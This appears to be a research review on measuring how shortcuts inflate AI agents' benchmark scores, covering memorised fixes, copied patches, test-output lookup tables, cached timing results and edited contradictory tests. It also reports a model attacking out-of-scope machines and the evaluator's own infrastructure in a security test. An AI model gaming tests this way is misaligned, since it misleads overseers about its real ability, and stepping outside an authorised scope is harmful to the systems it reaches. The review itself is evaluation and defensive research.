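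Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, replace B with about 20 reference models. They match the models' ranks on the two benchmarks, so that the fifth-best score on the new one corresponds to the fifth-best on the old one, and fit a smooth curve H through the pairs. The curve converts a score on the new benchmark into the score an ordinary model of that level would get on the old one:

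gap = S_old − H(S_new)

In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the old benchmark and 60% on the new one. Reference models that score 60% on the new benchmark score only 37% on the old one, because the old one is harder. The model's counterfactual score is therefore 37%, and the gap is 35 points, not the 12 points between its two scores.

To test the method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained small models on half of a benchmark and used the other half to measure the true gap. Across 61 such models, the estimates explained 94% of the variation in the true gaps. They also found that new problems work better than reworded ones. Among the models they had trained on GSM8k and detected with reworded problems, new problems gave an estimated gap 2.28 times as large on average. A model that remembers a bug fix will probably still recognise the bug in a rewritten report.

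The method measures only how much more a model gained from the exposure than the reference models did. If every model gained 10 points from memorised answers, every estimated gap would be zero. This would be a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, where all three models OpenAI questioned had memorised something.

A difference in skill can also look like memorisation. Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8k with another mathematics benchmark, MathQA, and found a 36-point gap for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. They suspect the format caused the gap, because GSM8k lets a model reason before it answers and MathQA doesn't. Zhang and colleagues kept the format the same in their comparison, and Phi-2 lost only 6%.

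### METR's public and private tasks

In March 2026, METR made a similar comparison with its time-horizon suite. Solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks, so METR recalculated each model's 50% time horizon from the private tasks alone. Most models' horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Memorised solutions could cause such a fall, but the two groups of tasks aren't matched. The public group contains all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, so removing it removes a whole type of work. METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that the older model didn't always pass, and found that RE-Bench accounted for nearly all of the difference:

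| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small-scale scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation on other tests too. METR therefore suspects that a handful of tasks, rather than memorisation, shifted the result.

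That explanation is more convincing than memorisation, though the evidence is thin. Anthropic's statement comes from an interested party, and a model can use a solution that it wouldn't recite when asked. On the other hand, RE-Bench had been public since 2024, so Opus 4.5 could have memorised it too. The estimate also depends on the curve fitted to the results. METR found that a different, equally reasonable curve could lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR would need private optimisation tasks of about the same length to separate the two explanations. If Opus 4.6 passed those as often as it passes RE-Bench, memorisation would explain little of its 12-hour horizon.

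### Hidden tests beside visible ones

Instead of new tasks, an evaluator can give the same submission a second set of tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 programming tasks this way, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see and run tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The difference in pass rates is what Zhao and colleagues call the reward hacking gap:

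Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and had its program look them up. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, so Δ is 97 points.

The inflation gap is smaller than that. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run dropped it because the table scored higher. The shortcut raised the visible score by 44 points over the compiler's, and further work without the shortcut might have reduced that difference. The hidden score of zero is accurate for the table, but the agent could clearly have scored higher without the shortcut.

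Most of the measured gaps don't come from shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that features which worked separately but failed together were far more common. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't handle columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking because a program that met the specification would pass both sets. But a program written without shortcuts will also do worse on tests that combine features if it has a few bugs. If each of three features works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs all three will pass only 73% of the time, which is a gap of 17 points without any shortcut.

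The same problem affects the main result, that stronger models have smaller gaps. Nearly all models pass nearly all the visible tests, and the stronger ones pass more of the hidden tests. They may take fewer shortcuts, or they may write better software. The largest gaps also grow with the size of the program, by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, as one would expect if the parts of big programs are hard to fit together.

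An evaluator could estimate the difference in difficulty by having the same agents write the programs from the specification alone. Those agents couldn't tailor their code to either set of tests, so any gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests would reflect how much harder the hidden tests are. Subtracting that gap from Δ would give a better estimate of how much access to the visible tests had inflated the score.

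### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the question of difficulty by making the honest score zero. It changes the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, the description may specify a function that returns 2 for a certain input, while the changed test requires 3. The agent can read and edit the tests, but is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests are wrong. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other.

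The counterfactual score on these altered tasks is zero, so the whole pass rate is inflation. Using that rate to correct a score on the original benchmark assumes that the agent cheats successfully at the same rate on the ordinary tasks it doesn't solve honestly. If the agent solves a share s of ordinary tasks honestly and cheats successfully on a share u of the rest, its observed score is s + u(1 − s). If the observed score is 80% and u is 54%, s is about 57%.

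But u depends heavily on the set-up. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. With u at 9%, the same calculation gives an s of 78%. On another set of impossible tasks, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. When the agents couldn't see the tests, as in the real SWE-bench, they almost never passed. The altered tasks also aren't representative of the tasks an agent would fail honestly. Models cheated more on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because they need to understand the code before they can work around a test.

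ImpossibleBench therefore measures an agent's tendency to cheat under particular conditions and gives no counterfactual score for the original tasks. But because every passing trace contains a violation, an evaluator can measure the share a judge model catches without hand-labelling any. Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65% on the SWE-bench tasks, and both it and a smaller model caught 86–89% on simpler programming problems. In some of the missed cases, the agent had explained the contradictory behaviour as "backward compatibility". These catch rates could replace the hand-labelled sensitivity in the Rogan–Gladen correction, but only for audits of similar shortcuts.

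### A model for leaked exam questions

Examiners had this problem long before AI developers did. They reuse questions to save money, and some candidates learn the reused questions in advance. According to *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?*, most methods for detecting this compare a candidate's answers to new and reused questions. Shu, Henson and Luecht (2013), in *Using Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model to Detect Test Cheating*, built a model from this comparison that also estimates what the candidate would have scored without seeing the questions in advance.

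The model gives each candidate two abilities. The true ability, θₜ, governs the answers to secure questions, and the cheating ability, θ꜀, governs the answers to exposed ones. Each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

θ = θ꜀ if T = 1 and G = 1, and θ = θₜ otherwise

G is 1 if the question is exposed. T, the "gate", is 1 if the candidate's cheating ability is higher than their true ability. A candidate with T = 0 answers every question with their true ability, even the exposed ones.

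Evaluators could apply this to an agent by treating tasks as exam questions. Suppose a benchmark has 40 secure tasks and 60 exposed ones, half of which are harder than the rest. The agent's θₜ is 0 and its θ꜀ is 2.

| Tasks | Difficulty | Chance of passing with the exposure | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 secure | 0 | 0.50 (no exposure) | 0.50 |
| 30 exposed | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 30 exposed | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

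The expected observed score is 20 + 26.4 + 21.9, or about 68. Without the exposure it is 20 + 15 + 8.1, or about 43, so the inflation gap is 25 points. Assuming that the agent would pass exposed tasks at the same rate as secure ones gives 50, which is too high because half of the exposed tasks are harder than any secure one.

With only forty secure tasks, the corrected score would have a standard error of about 7 points even if the evaluator knew every task's difficulty exactly. The evaluator must also estimate the difficulties of exposed tasks from the results of models or people who hadn't seen the answers. Otherwise, the tasks will look too easy and the corrected score will be too high.

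The way the gated model represents cheating ability may not suit agents either. *Detecting Test Cheating Using a Deterministic, Gated Item Response Theory Model* (Shu, 2010) criticised an earlier model for assuming that cheats always answer leaked questions correctly, since people remember them imperfectly. In the gated model, a candidate who has seen the leaked questions is therefore still less likely to answer a hard one correctly than an easy one, like the agent in the table, which passes 73% of the harder exposed tasks and 88% of the others. This is reasonable if the agent only half remembers a fix, but an agent that copies a complete fix will pass a hard task as easily as an easy one, so the earlier model's assumption fits it better.

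The gated model also needs a list of the exposed questions. *Advancing test security* warns that methods of this kind perform much worse when the list is wrong or incomplete. Examiners can at least check which questions they have used before. *Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* (Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues, 2019) did this for six exams at a Portuguese medical school, each with 100 questions, about 20 of them reused. The model flagged at most 3.4% of the students in any exam. In the paper's simulations, where 5% of students cheated, only 13–15% of the flagged students had cheated, so a flag alone would be poor grounds for accusing anyone.

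When the shortcut is remembering solutions from training data, the safest tasks to treat as secure are those written after the data was collected. Questioning the model, as OpenAI did, could identify some exposed tasks, but a model that fails to recite a fix may still remember enough of it to pass.

### Prediction from other benchmark scores

An evaluator with no secure tasks can still use the model's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and used other benchmark scores only to check it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to use such scores in place of a measurement, and it didn't convert them into a number.

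An evaluator would collect models with trustworthy results on both the target benchmark and several others, fit the relationship between those results, and use it to predict the suspect model's score on the target. Leaving out each trusted model in turn and predicting its known score would show how large the errors usually are. The errors will probably be larger for a new model that beats all the others, because the prediction then extends beyond the data.

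The other benchmarks must also be free of shortcuts. A model that searches for published fixes on one coding benchmark may well do so on the next, which would inflate the predicted score too. OpenAI supplied the scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the argument depended partly on how well OpenAI had dealt with shortcuts in its own tests. The long-term trend doesn't have that weakness, but it is little help in spotting a model that has jumped ahead of it, which was the possibility METR most needed to rule out.

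## Shortcut passes the agent would have earned anyway

The share of passes that an auditor flags can be much larger than the drop in score after sealing. On SWE-bench Pro, Jain reports that Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the published fix in 63% of its passes, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points in Cursor's strict harness. Both figures can be right because an agent may copy a fix it could have written itself. Estimating r, the share of flagged passes the agent would have earned anyway, requires both figures.

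### How Cursor counted the shortcuts

Cursor built an agent to audit 731 of Opus 4.8 Max's traces. This auditor read the problem statement and the whole trace, and judged only whether the model had retrieved the known answer. Cursor didn't tell it whether the run had passed. In 57% of the traces, the model found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository history.

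The examples in Jain's post differ in how much the agent probably needed the help. One agent asked GitHub which files a fix had changed, and the response also included the changes. This may only have saved the agent some time. Another agent obtained the hidden tests and hardcoded the error message they checked for. It may well have failed without the tests, since it would have had to guess the exact wording.

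### Estimating r from the two scores

Opus 4.8 Max passed 87.1% of the tasks in the standard harness. If 63% of those passes were copied, the copied passes make up 54.9% of all tasks. Counting them as failures would give a score of 32.2%, less than half of the 73.0% that the model scored in the strict harness.

The sealed score comes from all three groups of tasks:

73.0 = 54.9r + 32.2k + 12.9g

Here k is the share of the other passes that the model repeats in the sealed environment, and g is the share of its earlier failures that it now passes. With one equation and three unknowns, we need assumptions. The simplest are that the model repeats all its other passes (k = 1) and that failures stay failures (g = 0). Then:

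r = (73.0 − 32.2) / 54.9 = 0.74

On these assumptions, the model would have earned about three quarters of its flagged passes without the shortcut. In the language of principal strata, these are tasks it would solve either way. Relaxing the assumptions gives worst-case bounds:

| What we assume | Flagged passes the model would have earned anyway |
|---|---|
| Other passes repeat, and failures stay failures | 74% |
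| Only that failures stay failures | 74% to 100% |
| Only that other passes repeat | 51% to 74% |
| Neither | 51% to 100% |

Both ends of the widest range are hard to believe. An r of 51% would require the model to pass, without the answers, all 94 tasks it had failed with them. An r of 100% would require it to pass every task whose answer it had copied and fail 103 of the 236 it had passed on its own. Smaller changes in both directions tend to cancel out. If the model failed 24 of those 236 tasks and passed 30 of the 94, r would be 73%.

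No model in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored higher without the later commits, which is some indirect evidence that removing a shortcut rarely turns failures into passes. Kimi 2.6, for example, lost 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. But these are changes in the total score, which can hide gains on individual tasks.

Cursor's figures suggest that the model copied a fix and still failed on some tasks it might have passed by working on the bug itself. If the 57% refers to all 731 traces, the model copied a fix from the web in about 417 runs. Only about 401 of its passes involved a retrieved fix from any source, so at least about 16 of the runs with a copied fix must have failed.

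Chance also affects the estimate of r. The gap's 95% interval was about 10.8 to 17.4 points, which corresponds to an r between 68% and 80% on the simplest assumptions. If the model could still get some fixes through the package registries despite the seal, the sealed score is too high, and each excess point raises the estimate by about 1.8 points. If the auditor missed some copying, the estimate is too low. For example, if the model had copied 70% of its passes, r would be 77%.

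Dan and colleagues estimated this more directly on the same benchmark by rerunning copied passes with GitHub blocked. Their estimate is similar, at 68%, or 71% if 5% of the passes would have failed in any second run.

### Whether the audited runs are the scored runs

The calculation applies the 63% from the audit to the 87.1% from the standard harness. This is safe if both figures come from the same runs, but Jain never says that they do. The audit probably covered one complete run of the benchmark, since the auditor examined 731 traces and SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks. The 87.1% is also consistent with a single run, because 637 passes out of 731 rounds to 87.1%. That is weak evidence, since nearly three quarters of percentages with one decimal place match some whole number of passes out of 731.

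If Cursor audited a different run with the same settings, r would typically change by only about one point, because the flagged share would differ by chance by about 2 points between two such runs.

Different settings in the audited and scored runs would be a bigger problem. Suppose only the audited runs used the prompt that told the model to keep working without stopping, which encouraged hacking, and in the scored runs the model copied only 40% of its passes. Flagged passes would then make up 34.8% of the tasks, and r would be about 60%. The 74% therefore depends on the two sets of runs having the same settings, which is likely but which Cursor hasn't confirmed.

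### The IQuest-Coder-V1 correction

A smaller case shows the same pattern. IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Chinese hedge fund Ubiquant, released a family of coding models called IQuest-Coder-V1 on 1 January 2026. It first claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Readers of the traces it had published soon noticed that the model was finding fixes in later commits. According to a widely quoted count, 24.4% of the traces used `git log` to find the answer in the commit history. Yet IQuestLab's corrected score was 76.2%, only 5.2 points lower.

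The original account appears to be an issue on IQuestLab's GitHub page, which Wang and colleagues, who built the automated benchmark attacker, cite for the incident. They say the model got roughly a quarter of its *correct answers* this way, which is different from a quarter of its traces. With 500 tasks and 407 passes, 24.4% would be 122 traces or about 99 correct answers.

The available evidence on how IQuestLab made the correction is second-hand. *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), a review that appeared three days after the release, reports that IQuestLab reran the model in the official SWE-bench environment. The first evaluation had used outdated Docker images (the packaged environments in which the tasks run) that still contained the later commits. In IQuestLab's own paper, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the 76.2% comes from a standardised Docker environment.

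The scores support the review's account. If IQuestLab had simply counted the flagged passes as failures, the score would have fallen to about 61.5%. A score of 76.2% makes sense only if the model solved many of those tasks again.

With 99 flagged passes and the same two assumptions as for Opus, r is again 74%. If all 122 flagged traces were passes, r would be 79%. But this estimate is much less certain than the one for Opus. Single-run scores on this benchmark can vary by several points, so chance could explain much of a 5.2-point drop. If 13% of the tasks changed outcome between the two runs, the 95% interval for the drop would be about 2 to 8 points, and r could range from 58% to 89%.

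Without the two assumptions, we can't say anything about r. Flagged passes make up only about a fifth of the tasks, so changes on the rest could account for the whole difference in score. It's also unclear how many of the flagged runs copied a fix, because programmers use `git log` for many ordinary purposes.

The rerun scores also provide a test of the rescoring rules:

| | Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-bench Pro | IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified |
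|---|---|---|
| Flagged passes count as successes | 87.1% | 81.4% |
| Flagged passes count as failures | 32.2% | 61.5% |
| Flagged passes dropped | 71.5% | 76.8% |
| Rerun with the answers removed | 73.0% | 76.2% |

In both cases, dropping the flagged passes gives a score within 2 points of the rerun, while counting them as failures gives a score far too low. These two models may have looked up answers out of habit or because it was quicker, and not mainly because they were stuck. Two cases aren't enough to recommend dropping flagged passes for other agents, and an evaluator would need a rerun to check whether it gives the right score.

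### Shortcuts across model generations

If newer models stop taking shortcuts, we can also see whether they still pass the tasks where older models took them. Luo and colleagues compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI on samples of SWE-bench Pro tasks. They counted violations, their stricter category for passes an agent got by knowingly exploiting the benchmark.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
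|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

Violations rose steeply and then fell almost as steeply. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than it looks, because a task counts as a violation if any passing attempt contains one, and Opus 4.7 made three attempts at each task while Fable 5 made one. No model's rate exceeded 13% on the four other benchmarks in the study, so the high rates reflect SWE-bench Pro's exposures as much as the models.

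Fable 5.1 passed 24 (67%) of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had committed a violation, and 12 of the 13 that Fable 5 had passed without one. The comparison is limited to these 49 tasks because Opus 4.7 had also passed them. Removing that restriction adds three tasks on which Fable 5 committed a violation. Fable 5.1 failed all three, which lowers the share to 62%. Fable 5.1 also committed four violations, so it may have passed as few as 20 of the 36 tasks without a violation.

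GPT-5.6 Sol passed 104 tasks, 71 of them with violations. GPT-6 Astra failed eight of the 104. Luo and colleagues don't say how many of those eight were among the 71, so Astra passed somewhere between 63 (89%) and all 71 of the tasks with violations. They do report the overlap for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Astra passed 6 of the 10 tasks on which Sol had committed a violation and 62 of the other 68.

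| Models and benchmark | Older model's tasks with a violation that the newer model passed | Older model's other passes that the newer model repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, SWE-bench Pro | 24 of 36 (67%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, SWE-bench Pro | 63–71 of 71 (89–100%) | 25–33 of 33 (76–100%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 62 of 68 (91%) |

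In the two comparisons with exact counts, the newer model was more likely to fail a task if the older one had used a shortcut on it. Some of those shortcuts probably affected the result, although the groups are so small that chance could explain much of the difference. Even so, the newer models passed most of the tasks on which the older ones had used shortcuts.

This is weaker evidence than a sealed rerun of the same agent. Astra is newer and may be able to fix bugs that Sol couldn't, so its passes don't prove that Sol could have passed without the shortcut. This would make r look too high. Selection has the opposite effect, because the comparison starts from tasks that Sol passed, and even the same model would fail some of them on a second attempt.

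Selection may be particularly strong in the OpenAI sample. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 tasks, which suggests that Luo and colleagues chose from tasks both models were known to have passed. GPT-5.1 Codex committed no violation on 70 of the 71 tasks where Sol did. The judges called 29 of its passes unearned for other reasons, so the older model legitimately passed at least 41 of the tasks where Sol took a shortcut. That would be striking in a random sample, but if the researchers selected tasks that GPT-5.1 Codex had passed, it shows only that these tasks were solvable without cheating.

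Selection also affects the violation rates. The rates cover only passes, so a task drops out of a model's rate if the model stops exploiting it and then fails. Luo and colleagues checked the size of this effect by recalculating Fable 5's rate on only the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. The rate fell from 73% to 67%, so selection explains only about 7 points of the 62-point difference between the models.

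Luo and colleagues also used stored runs and didn't check that every model had the same access to the repository history and the internet. Across all five benchmarks, violations that used the history fell from 33 with Fable 5 to 7 with Fable 5.1, and from 84 with Sol to 1 with Astra. The newer models may have stopped looking for fixes, or someone may have removed the fixes from their environments, so Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment. The second explanation would be more convenient for estimating r, because the newer runs would then resemble sealed reruns, though with a different model.

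### Choosing between the flagged share and the gap

The flagged share describes how an agent obtained its passes, so it is useful for checking how often the agent copies existing work or whether a new version has stopped doing so. It is a poor guide to how much the score will change. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, tasks with violations fell by 35 out of 70, and passes fell by 16. Between Sol and Astra, tasks with violations fell by 71 out of 104, but passes fell by only 8.

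The gap shows how much the score depended on access to the answers, so it is the better guide to how the agent would perform on unsolved bugs. However, it covers only the access that the evaluator removed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that leaked repository history inflated pass rates on SWE-bench Pro by up to 6.9%. Cursor blocked web access as well as repository history and found a gap of 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max, which had taken most of its fixes from the web.

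Agents can also rank differently by share of passes copied than by points lost. Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points in Cursor's strict harness, more than Opus 4.8 Max, but Jain doesn't report how many of Composer's passes were copied. If the strict harness affected only copied passes, at least 28% of Composer's passes were copied. So Composer could have copied less than half as often as Opus and still depended more on copying.

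Jain's claim that reward hacking is "swamping" gains in intelligence concerns how much scores improve with and without access to the answers. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 at maximum effort beats Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one. More than half of the apparent improvement disappeared when the answers were removed. An audit that found copying in 63% of passes couldn't have shown this, because the newer model might have been able to solve all of those tasks without copying.

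## When using the shortcut is itself a skill

Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 points on SWE-bench Pro when Cursor removed the published fixes, but calling those points inflation assumes that finding a fix isn't part of the skill being tested. Programmers search old commits and the web every day, and most would consider it a waste of time to write a fix that somebody has already published. A score without the shortcut may leave out an ability that the benchmark's users want.

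### Drawing a line through one skill

Searching a repository's history can help an agent understand a line of code, but it may also reveal the commit that fixed the bug. The agent can't know whether the search will reveal the fix until it runs the command. An evaluator who forbids the search to block the shortcut therefore also blocks honest work.

In a repository, the evaluator can at least separate legitimate history from the shortcut by deleting only the commits made after the bug report. The web is harder to divide. In the discussion under a bug report, one comment may describe the symptoms, the next name the faulty function, and another contain most of a patch. Someone has to decide how much of this an honest agent may read, and the counterfactual score depends on that decision.

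The invented scores below show how much it can matter. Two agents attempt the same 100 tasks under four conditions, each of which adds something to the one before. The gap at access level a is:

gap(a) = S(everything) − S(a)

| What the agent can reach | Agent A | Agent B | A's gap | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 48 | 63 | 38 | 21 |
| Documentation | 60 | 65 | 26 | 19 |
| Issue discussion as well | 71 | 67 | 15 | 17 |
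| Merged fix as well | 86 | 84 | 0 | 0 |

Agent A's score climbs steadily as it gains access to more sources, so its inflation gap could be 38, 26 or 15 points, depending on whether the evaluator counts documentation and issue discussions as part of the job. An evaluator who also considers the merged fix fair would find no gap. Agent B's score barely changes until it can see the merged fix, so its gap is between 17 and 21 points for any evaluator who considers that fix a shortcut. The ranking also depends on which sources the evaluator allows, because B is ahead with documentation alone and A is ahead once both can read the discussions. Unlike the consistency failures described earlier, this ambiguity would remain even if the evaluator could block each source with no side effects.

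The line's position hardly matters for an agent like B, so it would be worth measuring a real curve of this kind before arguing about where to put the line. *RealSWE* (2026) has a similar design, but it varies what the user's request contains instead of what the agent can look up. Its 381 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Each bug report contains five categories of information, and the evaluator can include any combination of them. This allows up to 32 versions of a report, so the measured effect of one category needn't depend on the order in which the evaluator adds them. Few tasks suit this design, however. Of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, only 19 had every category the design needs.

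### Caching in a timing benchmark

Sometimes an evaluator can let an agent keep using an ability and remove only the gain from using it as a shortcut. Caching, or storing a result so that the program needn't compute it again, is a standard way to make software faster. Shao and colleagues constructed a case in which caching defeated a timing benchmark. The task was to write a fast load-balancing routine for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to a few of its many specialised parts. The harness ran the routine three times to warm up and then timed it on the same inputs. The agent's code stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed phase, which took about 0.009 milliseconds.

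A ban on caching would also stop the agent from reusing intermediate results in ways that help on any input. Shao and colleagues instead suggest changing the inputs after the warm-up or clearing the stored state. With new inputs, the agent can still cache, but it benefits only as much as caching helps on inputs it hasn't seen.

Even here, the right comparison depends on the work the benchmark stands for. Suppose the routine takes 5 milliseconds on a new input (an invented figure), and a share h of the inputs in real use repeat earlier ones. The average time in milliseconds is:

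0.009h + 5(1 − h)

This is 5 with no repeats and about 2.5 if half the inputs repeat. The original benchmark in effect set h to 1, and the repaired one sets it to 0. The load on a large model keeps changing, so 0 is probably more realistic for this routine. For a web server that gets the same requests all day, a test without repeats would undervalue a good cache.

Shao and colleagues argue that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needed that capability to succeed. The cache example supports their view. The code broke no rule and would look sensible to a reviewer, but the measured time had nothing to do with how fast the routine runs. An auditor who checked only whether each action was allowed would have missed the problem.

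They found the same weakness in an AutoLab task that times a sorting program five times on the same 50 million numbers. The agent wrote a real sorting program and didn't exploit the repetition. They would repair the task anyway, because a benchmark shouldn't depend on the current agent not using a loophole.

### A published sorting network

It is much harder to say which capability AutoLab's sorting-network task requires. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which swaps two values if they are in the wrong order. Shao and colleagues describe the intended capability as searching for a network with as few comparators as possible, so they count using the published 60-comparator network as a shortcut.

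Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe their task differently in *AutoLab*. They say that improving on the starting network takes either a careful search or "reproducing the literature's hand-tuned optimal layouts". They also place the task in the lower of their two difficulty tiers, which is for textbook problems with well-known techniques. But the name they chose, `discover_sorting`, suggests that they hoped for more than recall.

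Recall is probably what they got. The starting network has 80 comparators, and a network with m comparators scores:

(80 − m) / 20

GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 each averaged 0.85 over three runs, and each model's best score was also 0.85. All nine runs must therefore have ended with 63 comparators, the size of a network that Ken Batcher published in 1968. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 60 in all three of its runs. If the agents had searched independently, some of them would probably have stopped at 61, 62 or 64.

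The score without the shortcut then depends on what the agent is allowed to recall. If it may recall any network, there is no gap. If only the 60-comparator network is ruled out, an agent that remembers Batcher's network still scores 0.85, and the gap is 0.15. If every published construction is ruled out, the agent has to search for a network itself and might not improve on the starting one, so the gap could be as large as 1.

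A sealed environment can't help, because the sorting networks are in the model's memory. Shao and colleagues recommend a new or unpublished version of the problem. Changing the number of inputs wouldn't be enough, since a public web page, *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, lists the best networks its author knows of for up to 32 inputs. An unusual restriction, such as a ban on comparators between certain pairs of inputs, might force the model to search for a network instead of recalling one.

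The two teams also disagree about a task in which the agent picks training examples from 19 sources to make a model better at following formatting instructions. Shao and colleagues list the source labels as an exposure because they reveal which examples contain such instructions, but they don't call the scores misleading. Xu and colleagues say that working out which sources will help is the challenge.

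### The case for judging by outcome

One of Xu and colleagues' checks on their tasks is that a higher score must require a better implementation. A network with 60 comparators is better than one with 80, whoever discovered it. This is close to the view that only the outcome counts, but they don't state that view as a general principle, and in a game-playing task, for instance, they forbid lookup tables.

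There is a good argument for treating use of the shortcut as a skill, even if no one is committed to defending that view. Someone who needs a sorting network for a chip wants the smallest one known, and would rather hire an engineer who looks it up in a minute than one who spends a week deriving a worse one. The same applies to many bugs. If a company runs an old copy of jq with a bug that the maintainers fixed years ago, the best repair is usually to install a newer version, and an agent that writes its own patch instead is doing the job badly.

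Judging by outcome still rules out some shortcuts. The cached routine is no faster on new inputs, so its outcome is poor despite its score, and an empty chapter summary is worthless whatever score the harness gives it. Judging by outcome works less well when a task stands in for other tasks. A bug that maintainers fixed in 2019 doesn't need fixing again. People run the benchmark to find out how an agent will do on bugs that are still open, and a copied fix is weak evidence of that.

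### Attacking the grader in a security test

In hacking tests, models can use the skill being tested to attack the test itself. AISI asks models to find a hidden string in a simulated network, within a defined scope. Some models instead attacked machines that weren't the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the solution.

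In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model wrote code and ran it on a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

The honest score on an impossible task is zero, and it would still have been zero if the attack had worked. But a successful attack on a real, defended system might be better evidence of hacking ability than solving the original puzzle. A safety evaluator who wants to know how dangerous the model is shouldn't ignore that evidence. A company that wants to hire a tester for its own network would count the same attack against the model, since professional testers agree on a scope in advance and staying inside it is part of the job. Because one number can't meet both needs, it would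 be better to score the task by the intended route and report attacks outside the scope separately.

On CVE-Bench, some agents crashed the target server by flooding it. Real attackers do this too, but it takes little skill and doesn't show whether the agent can exploit the vulnerability named in the task. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a new rule that counts such attempts as failures.

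By contrast, CAISI relaxed its rule against looking up any additional information about the vulnerability. Agents may now download the target's source code, because human researchers would often do so, but not detailed analyses or working attacks. A researcher might find all of these with the same search.

Legitimate lookups can be hard to distinguish from shortcuts in cryptography puzzles. CAISI lists FactorDB, a public database of numbers and their factors, among the legitimate uses of the internet that it saw. An agent that uses it is looking up a published answer, much like looking up a sorting network, but factoring is normally one step of the puzzle, and the agent still has to notice that it helps. In a test of factoring itself, the same lookup would be a shortcut.

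### What the benchmark is meant to measure

Shao and colleagues' principle requires someone to say what the intended capability is, and benchmark designers often don't. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmarks from the reports on three recent frontier models. They found an explicit statement of what the benchmark was meant to measure for only two of eight, and left the ninth out of this part of the analysis because its announcement contained too little information. For SWE-bench Pro, they had to infer "software development capability" from a description of its tasks.

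That phrase doesn't settle whether looking up a fix is a shortcut, because software development includes reading other people's fixes, but bug fixing in a narrower sense may not. Hamin and Edelman's definition of cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* has the same weakness, because it depends on what a task is intended to measure. Shao and colleagues also rely on convention in places, such as when they treat reading the source code of public software packages as a normal part of the work on one machine-learning research benchmark.

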